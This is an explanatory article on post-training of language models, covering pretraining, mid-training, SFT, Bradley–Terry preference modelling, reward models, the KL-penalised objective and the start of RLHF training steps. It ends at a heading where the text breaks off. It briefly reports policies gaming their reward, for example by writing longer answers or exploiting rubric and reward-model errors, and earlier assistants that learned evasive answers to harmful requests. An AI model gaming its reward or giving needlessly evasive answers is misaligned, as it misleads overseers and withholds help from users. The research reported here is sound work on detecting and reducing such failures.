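# From pretraining to preference-trained assistants: reward models, RLHF, DPO and SimPO

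## From predicting text to answering questions: the stages and the ideas they share

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of documents to predict what comes next, a stage called pretraining. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that replies to what a person asks. Part of post-training uses example answers that somebody has written. Another part uses judgements from a person or another AI model, who reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

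Researchers disagree about how best to use those judgements. The main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). All three start from a model that has already gone through the earlier stages, so this section covers those stages first.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To produce text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

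The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to represent, so programs add logarithms instead:

log P(x) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a text begins "The cat" and continues with the tokens "sat", "on" and "mats", to which the model gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the continuation is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' natural logarithms, −1.39 − 0.22 − 0.69 = −2.30. The training loss, called cross-entropy, is the same number with its sign flipped, 2.30. If an update raises the probability of "sat" to 0.5, the loss on this text drops to 1.61. Pretraining repeats such updates over the whole corpus. Lambert points out in *Course Prereqs* that this is ordinary supervised learning in which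 the labels come from the text itself. Since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, an extra token can never raise the total, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones. This becomes a problem when a method uses log-probability as a score.

Pretraining uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course based on Lambert's RLHF textbook. Lambert adds that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they use.

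### Why a base model continues a question

The cross-entropy loss rewards the model for giving high probability to whatever came next in the corpus, and it has no term for what a user wants. On the web, a question is often followed by another question, a digression or a list of related facts. Lambert gives the example of a base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, answered in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

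Sometimes the continuation doesn't address the request at all. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that if GPT-3 were asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The model was predicting how such a line would continue on a random webpage.

Making the model bigger does not fix this by itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that made the post-training recipe standard. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Adding a few worked examples of good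 behaviour to the GPT-3 prompt reduced this to 71%.

Pure imitation would also reproduce the mistakes in the training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, a coding assistant should recognise common bugs but write code like the best programmers in its training data, who may be rare. Pretraining teaches the model the whole range of behaviour in the data, so something else has to select the behaviour people want.

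### Mid-training

The contrast between base model and assistant is less sharp than it used to be, because most developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. Mid-training keeps the pretraining loss but changes the data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) gives a working definition in which specialised text, such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted material, is mixed with ordinary pretraining text. The stage is longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining. Developers usually also cut the learning rate (the size of each update) quickly during this stage, as *ReMiT* (2026) describes. Some use mid-training to lengthen the passages a model can handle or to add languages. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the name reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

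Liu and colleagues tested what mid-training contributes. They pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, switched partway to one of five specialised mixtures, and then fine-tuned each model on a target dataset. For the largest model, a mixture with 20% code reduced the final loss on Python code from 2.17 to 1.89, and a mathematics mixture reduced the loss on school maths problems from 0.94 to 0.85. Mixtures that did not match the target dataset had almost no effect. A mixture containing general instructions also had almost no effect, though instructions made up only 5% of it. Keeping some web text in the mix gave better results on the target task than switching entirely to specialised data, and the model forgot less of its original text. Liu and colleagues argue that mid-training moves the model part of the way towards the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning has less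 to change. The models were tiny by current standards, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean better answers, but the explanation fits how developers use mid-training.

The stages are no longer clearly separate. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes mid-training data that already includes worked reasoning and overlaps strongly with the next stage. Lambert also doubts whether there is still a "true base model", one with hardly any ability to reason step by step in writing.

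### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example prompts with good answers. It differs from pretraining in the format of the text and in which tokens count towards the loss.

The format comes from a chat template. Developers store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for background instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The template turns the list into one string, in which each message starts with a special marker token and the name of its role, and ends with another marker. When it is the model's turn, the string ends with the marker and role name that open an assistant message, and the model generates tokens until it produces the closing marker. The assistant is therefore still continuing a document, but fine-tuning has taught it that in this kind of document a helpful reply follows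 the user's message.

A base model may not have learned what the markers mean. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) had to use plain text with the base version of a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba, because chat-formatted prompts made the model produce gibberish.

The second detail is a mask on the loss. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, the SFT loss for one example is

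L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the model's probability. The sum runs over the answer only. If "sat on mats" were the answer to a fifty-token prompt, the loss would still be 2.30, however surprising the model found the prompt. The prompt affects the prediction, but the model gets no training in writing prompts. In a conversation with several turns, Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*, developers either train on every assistant message or only on the last. They also use a much lower learning rate than in pretraining, typically by a factor of ten to a hundred, because the dataset is narrow and the model could easily overfit it.

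For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations written by contractors. Datasets have grown since, mostly because other language models now write the answers. Lambert puts the SFT data at about 300 million tokens for Tülu 3 (2024) and about 20 billion for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 (2025).

### Are a thousand examples enough?

Some researchers considered that growth unnecessary. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange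 and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others themselves in a uniform, helpful tone.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. In a separate test on a smaller model, making the training set up to sixteen times as large brought no improvement, while filtering the examples for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. An adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample often led LIMA to give a poor answer, and it responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

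The main problem with this evidence is that it relies on preference judgements, which are sensitive to style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific model was far more accurate on school maths problems. But when GPT-4o judged the answers using LIMA's own instructions, it preferred those of the LIMA model, many of which were wrong. A thousand examples can evidently teach a model the manner of a good assistant without drawing out everything the base model could do.

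A weaker form of the hypothesis has held up better. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had already described post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 had but were hard to draw out with prompts, partly because the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert holds a similar view and calls it elicitation. The argument from compute is now weaker, since some developers use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

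### What demonstrations leave out

SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated answer, but its loss has no term for any other answer, and more demonstrations would not remove this limitation. If a model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 0.4, its loss is the same whether the remaining 0.6 lies on answers that are nearly as good or on confident falsehoods. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) makes the same point, that SFT shows a model how to answer an instruction but gives it no way to rank one answer above another.

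One way to supply the missing information is to add a penalty to SFT for answers that judges rejected, as *ORPO* (2024) does. During training, the log-probability of the rejected answers fell, while that of the preferred answers stayed about the same as with SFT alone.

Comparisons are also easier to produce than demonstrations of the same quality. Most people can say which of two poems is better, even though few could write a great one. Rafailov and colleagues likewise note that expert answers are often harder to collect than relative judgements. A comparison also applies to the whole answer, so it can reflect faults that no single token reveals, such as a wrong conclusion after ten sound steps.

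### From comparisons to scores

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In Lambert's example, the prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected answer mentions how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff".

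To learn from many such pairs, researchers need an assumption about how judgements arise. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends on the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

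Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5.

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example with one prompt and only three possible answers, A, B and C, whose true scores are 0, 1 and 2. Before preference training, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it is most likely to give the worst answer and least likely to give the best. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B beats A with probability σ(1 − 0) = 0.73. C beats B with the same probability, because the gap is the same, and C beats A with probability σ(2 − 0) = 0.88. Adding 10 to every score would leave these win probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between scores, so comparisons can be used to estimate those differences but not the scores' absolute level.

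This convenient assumption can be wrong. A single score per answer cannot represent judges who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when people weigh different qualities. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". Developers also cannot observe the true scores, so they must estimate them from the comparisons. RLHF uses a separate reward model to do this.

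### Improving the answers without drifting too far

Once answers have scores, the aim is to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, written π, which is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In the standard set-up described in Lambert's *Training Overview*, a whole answer counts as a single action and receives a single score. Training aims to raise the expected score, which is the average score of answers drawn from the policy. In the example, it starts at 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

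Maximising that average alone would put all the probability on C. This might be acceptable with true scores, but it is risky with estimates. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. The estimated scores are accurate only for the kind of answers that judges compared, so a policy that moves too far can produce answers whose scores are unreliable. The policy can also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the SFT model, as a reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it.

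They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ πref) = Σ π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / πref(y | x)]

with the sum over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose training moves the policy in the example from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Answer A contributes 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) = −0.21, B contributes 0.4 × log(0.4/0.3) = 0.12, and C contributes 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) = 0.33. The total is about 0.24. The order of the two distributions matters: with the roles of policy and reference swapped, the result is 0.22. A real model has far too many possible answers to sum over, so programs sample some from the policy and average the logarithm of the ratio.

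The objective that RLHF and DPO share combines the two quantities:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

Developers choose the number β (beta), which sets how heavily the objective penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move further away to get a higher reward. The objective has the following values for three policies in the example.

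| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected score | KL from reference | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (the reference) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0, 0, 1 (always C) | 2.0 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.77 |

At β = 1, the moderate shift scores highest of the three, and always answering C scores lower than no training, even though C is the best answer. At β = 0.1, always answering C scores highest. The policy that exactly maximises the objective has a simple formula, which is the starting point for DPO.

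### Where the answers come from

The objective averages over answers drawn from the policy, which changes during training. The answers in a comparison dataset may have come from elsewhere, such as an earlier version of the model or a different model. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training samples new answers from the current policy and obtains scores or judgements for them. Data is on-policy if the model being trained produced it. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy training as a special case of online training, so a method that mixes in answers from slightly older versions of the policy is online but not strictly on-policy.

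Researchers use "online", "offline" and "on-policy" inconsistently. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds no agreed definition of online and offline. It counts RLHF as online, because a reward model scores fresh answers during training, and DPO as offline. But it also cites researchers who call RLHF offline when the reward model stays fixed, because they argue that a fixed model cannot reliably substitute for the environment that should supply the feedback. According to *Definitions*, the glossary of Lambert's RLHF Book, people who work on preference training often use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers that the model produced before the preference stage began. In the strict sense, such data stops being on-policy after the first update.

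A developer can also run DPO on one batch of comparisons, sample new answers from the improved model, collect judgements on them and repeat. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls such schemes only partially online, since new data arrives in batches between updates. So although people usually run DPO offline, its loss does not require it.

### Three positions

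RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on new answers it generates, rewarding high scores and penalising drift from the reference model. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by how far the policy has raised or lowered its probability relative to the frozen reference model. SimPO, which followed in 2024, drops the reference model as well and scores an answer by the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it.

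## The reward model: turning comparisons into a score

Judges can compare only a limited number of answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy produces. These scores come from a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on preference pairs so that the number estimates how much a judge would like an answer.

### Collecting the comparisons

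For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It used a screening test to select people who were good at spotting harmful text and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Researchers wrote instructions for the contractors and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts, most of which were written by customers who had tried earlier versions of the models.

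Pairs from one ranking overlap, because each answer appears in K − 1 of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses. This also took less compute, because the model had to process each answer only once.

### From a language model to a single number

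At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that summarises the text so far. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that has a single output. They feed in the prompt and the answer together and read the output at the final token, where the hidden state can reflect the whole answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the score as

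r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

where φ is the hidden state and η is a list of weights of the same length (4,096 numbers for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters). Training adjusts η and the language model underneath it.

The loss for one preference pair is

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ of the score gap is the probability of the judge's recorded choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, just as the pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the next token. Suppose a judge chose answer B over answer A, and the reward model gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0. The gap is 1, the predicted probability is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31.

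| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the judge's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Each update pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with a strength of one minus the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred. The strength is 0.27 when the chosen score is higher by 1 and 0.73 when it is lower by 1, so pairs the model ranks in the wrong order influence training more.

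If judges always agreed, the model could keep lowering the loss by widening the gap, but when they disagree, too wide a gap raises the loss. Suppose 73% of judges choose B and 27% choose A. The average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.86 at a gap of 3, because at a wide gap each choice of A adds a large loss. The loss is lowest when the gap predicts the same split as the judges', which here is a gap of about 1.

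Some developers also ask judges how much better the chosen answer is. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so that strongly preferred answers needed a larger gap over the rejected ones. Lambert notes that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3, after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

### Why only differences count

Like the win probabilities, the loss stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount. The shift can vary from prompt to prompt, because judges never compare answers to different prompts. If a poem gets a score of 4 and a solution to an equation gets 2, the poem is not necessarily the better answer.

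This ambiguity does not change which policy is best. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt raises the expected reward of every policy by 100, so their order stays the same. Developers can therefore set the zero point wherever is convenient. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the demonstrations written by contractors averaged 0.

### Whose preferences does it learn?

Pairs of InstructGPT labellers agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. In a second group, whose judgements the researchers did not use for training, the figure was 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates high for such a complex task, but two labellers still disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons.

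The researchers then tested whether the reward model had learned only the habits of the labellers it was trained on. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The 6-billion-parameter reward models predicted the choices of the held-out labellers 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers in the training data. The second figure is about the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. The small drop shows that the scores also applied to new labellers, though these came from the same pool of contractors.

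That pool consisted mostly of English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the data by deciding what the instructions should say, and OpenAI's customers did so by writing most of the prompts. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues list these influences and say that nobody can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

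A single score hides whether judges disagree strongly or barely have a preference. Suppose 73% of judges strongly prefer a blunt answer and 27% strongly prefer a gentle one. The reward model will learn a score gap of about 1. It would learn the same gap if every judge found the answers nearly equal and picked the blunt one 73% of the time. In the first case the policy should perhaps adapt to the user, but the score doesn't reward it for doing so. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons, so the data could not show which prompts were controversial. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group, or training models that can take on the preferences of different groups.

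*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by how well they match the preferences of individual users, then compares this ranking with the quality of the answers the models help to produce. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward models picked the best of several answers and 0.37 when they guided reinforcement learning. Two earlier personalised tests reached 0.14 at most. Even the new test is therefore a weak guide to which reward model will serve individual users well.

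### Judgements from AI models

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and developers need new ones whenever they change what they want. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human judgements about harmlessness with judgements from a language model. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution. They had an assistant trained only to be helpful criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to the principles, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. They sampled two answers from this model for each of a set of harmful prompts and asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which answer better satisfied a principle. They then trained a reward model in the usual way on a mixture of these AI judgements and human judgements about helpfulness.

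Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human judgements of harm. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Earlier crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the older assistants had learned to give them.

Bai and colleagues also argue that the method is more transparent, since anyone can read ten principles, while tens of thousands of labels are too many for a person to read and summarise. But they acknowledge that automating the judgements could obscure how decisions get made, and that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way. With AI feedback, whose preferences count depends largely on who writes the principles and how the judging model interprets them.

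Anthropic still uses a constitution in training. It said in January 2026, when it announced a new version, that Claude uses the document to produce many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one explains the reasons behind them, and Anthropic expects these explanations to help the model in situations that no rule covers.

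### Reward models that write before they judge

A standard reward model outputs a score without reasons. It may have learned that judges tend to prefer long answers or bulleted lists, and the score would not reveal this. A generative reward model writes an assessment of the answers before giving a verdict or a score. Some also receive explicit criteria. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to reason about criteria in its prompt before scoring a text. A second round of training has the model review its assessment, with a high reward for correcting a wrong score and a heavy penalty for changing a right one.

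A reward model's written reasons can be poor even when its verdict is correct. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and the other is a clinical remark about the amygdala. A reward model correctly chose the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gave was the bulleted list.

To test whether this matters, the researchers compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy was almost the same on three standard tests (74.1% and 74.7% on one of them, HelpSteer3). The researchers then used each model to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, against 40% for Qwen3-14B.

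Training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-14B's share of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40% to 47%. When the researchers instead rewarded the model only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, the share fell to 29%. One weakness of these figures is that another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each assessment matched them, although the researchers checked its decisions against human annotators. *EnGRICH* (2026) relies more on people. It extracts criteria from human-written critiques and uses them to train a generative reward model on larger datasets that contain only verdicts.

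### Rubrics

Developers can also score answers with a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for quality. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model judges an answer on each criterion separately and a program combines the results into one number. Unlike a single overall verdict, the separate results show where an answer gained and lost points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program cannot simply check.

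HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics from experts, includes criteria with negative points. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, divided by the total of the positive points in the rubric. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about current medication, and subtract 4 for stating a wrong dose. An answer that advises emergency care but states a wrong dose and doesn't ask about medication scores (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125.

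*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of the HealthBench examples to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The larger Qwen3-32B graded their answers. *Writer-R1* (2026) applies rubrics to creative and other open-ended writing. Its grader gives each criterion a whole-number score, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum possible. If the grader returns nothing usable, the answer gets a default reward of 0.4.

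Rubrics can be useful even when a program can check the final answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can distinguish good from bad reasoning among correct answers. But the reward still depends on the judge that applies the criteria, and a policy can learn to exploit a rubric as it can any other reward.

### Testing a reward model

The simplest test of a reward model uses comparisons it was not trained on. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, measures how often a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. It also covers models trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a score for any answer. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

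*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations that had not appeared in other benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth category, ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps among the right ones. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1 over the six categories but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

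A reward model's benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how well the model performs in use. Malik and colleagues first tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answers they selected was 0.87.

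The benchmark was a much poorer guide to reinforcement learning. The researchers used the PPO algorithm to train the same policy with 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced weak policies, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had started from a different model than the policy, for instance Meta's Llama Instruct instead of Tülu 3. Results also suffered when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the top-ranked reward model.

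The size of the reward model also matters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same policy. The largest gave the best results on a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. The policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Again, a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy.

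### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

This is partly because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning use the scores differently. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, so only the ranking matters. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores matters too. Each update makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes.

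Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, over answers drawn from the policy. If the policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.45. A second reward model with scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 ranks the answers just as accurately, but its variance is only 0.0045. A developer could fix this by multiplying the scores by ten. The problem is harder to fix when a reward model spreads its scores widely over other answers but barely separates the ones this policy is likely to give. The researchers put all their reward models on a common scale so that differences in units would not affect the comparison.

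They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The result holds however accurate the reward model is. They also proved, for a simplified policy in which each answer has its own adjustable parameter, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. Training is fast with the inaccurate model if it gives a single good answer a much higher score than every other answer.

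An experiment with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, showed the same effect. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of data. The one trained entirely on answers from the policy ranked 66% of such answers correctly and had a variance of 0.63. They built a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order, which gave perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The policy trained with this sixth model improved much more slowly in true reward than policies trained with less accurate models. After one pass over the prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures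 come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be extreme, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful.

Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. In the first two passes or so, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true quality of policies trained on learned reward models levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several policies and found that the best choice depended on the policy. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results from reward models with a different origin than the policy.

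*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that a wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the policy's average or if the policy almost never gives that answer, and that some mistakes even help. In a simple version of the analysis, the push on each answer is its probability times its score minus the average, or probability × (score − average). With the true scores in the example, B and C both get a push of 0.15, because B is mediocre but more common. If the reward model wrongly scores B at 0, the average falls to 0.2, the push on C rises to 0.18 and the push on B becomes −0.06. The policy then moves towards C, the best answer, and away from B, where it might otherwise have stalled.

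Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design an accuracy measure that ignores mistakes likely to be harmless. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers still have no reliable way to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning without first training with it.

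### The case for a separate scorer

A separate reward model is one more model to train and run, and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes. But developers can examine the reward model before using it to train a policy. They can check whether it scores long answers or harmful advice too highly, and fix the problem first. A benchmark score can rule out the worst reward models, though it does not guarantee a good policy.

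Developers can also use the same reward model for several jobs. Malik and colleagues list reinforcement learning, filtering training data, and choosing among a deployed model's answers. OpenAI used its reward model to decide which version of the fine-tuned InstructGPT model to keep. Reuse works less well across model families, as the PPO experiments showed.

The most important advantage of a reward model is that it can score answers no person has seen. Labellers ranked a fixed set of answers, mostly from the fine-tuned model, but the policy produces different ones as it improves, and the reward model can score each of these immediately. For the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and the reward model scored every answer the policy produced.

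## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change how the policy writes. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, that a run often takes thousands of batches or more.

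### One training step

For each prompt in the batch, the policy samples an answer and the reward model scores it. The program then subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / πref(y | x)]

The average of the logarithm over answers from the policy is the KL divergence, so the average of R is the objective that RLHF and DPO share. In the earlier three-answer example, the true scores of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. If training has moved the policy from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and β is 0.1, answer C gets 2 − 0.1 × log(0.3/0.1) = 1.89. Answer A gets a small bonus because it is now less likely than under the reference model, so its value is 0 − 0.1 × log(0.3/0.6) = 0.07. B gets 0.97. The average over the policy is 0.98, the same value as in the earlier table.

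The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so programs usually apply the penalty separately at each token. They add the reward model's score only at the last token.

Next, the program subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy would normally get, from the reward. The difference is called the advantage. The update raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the advantage is positive, meaning the answer did better than expected, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512, with β set to 0.02.

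### The policy gradient

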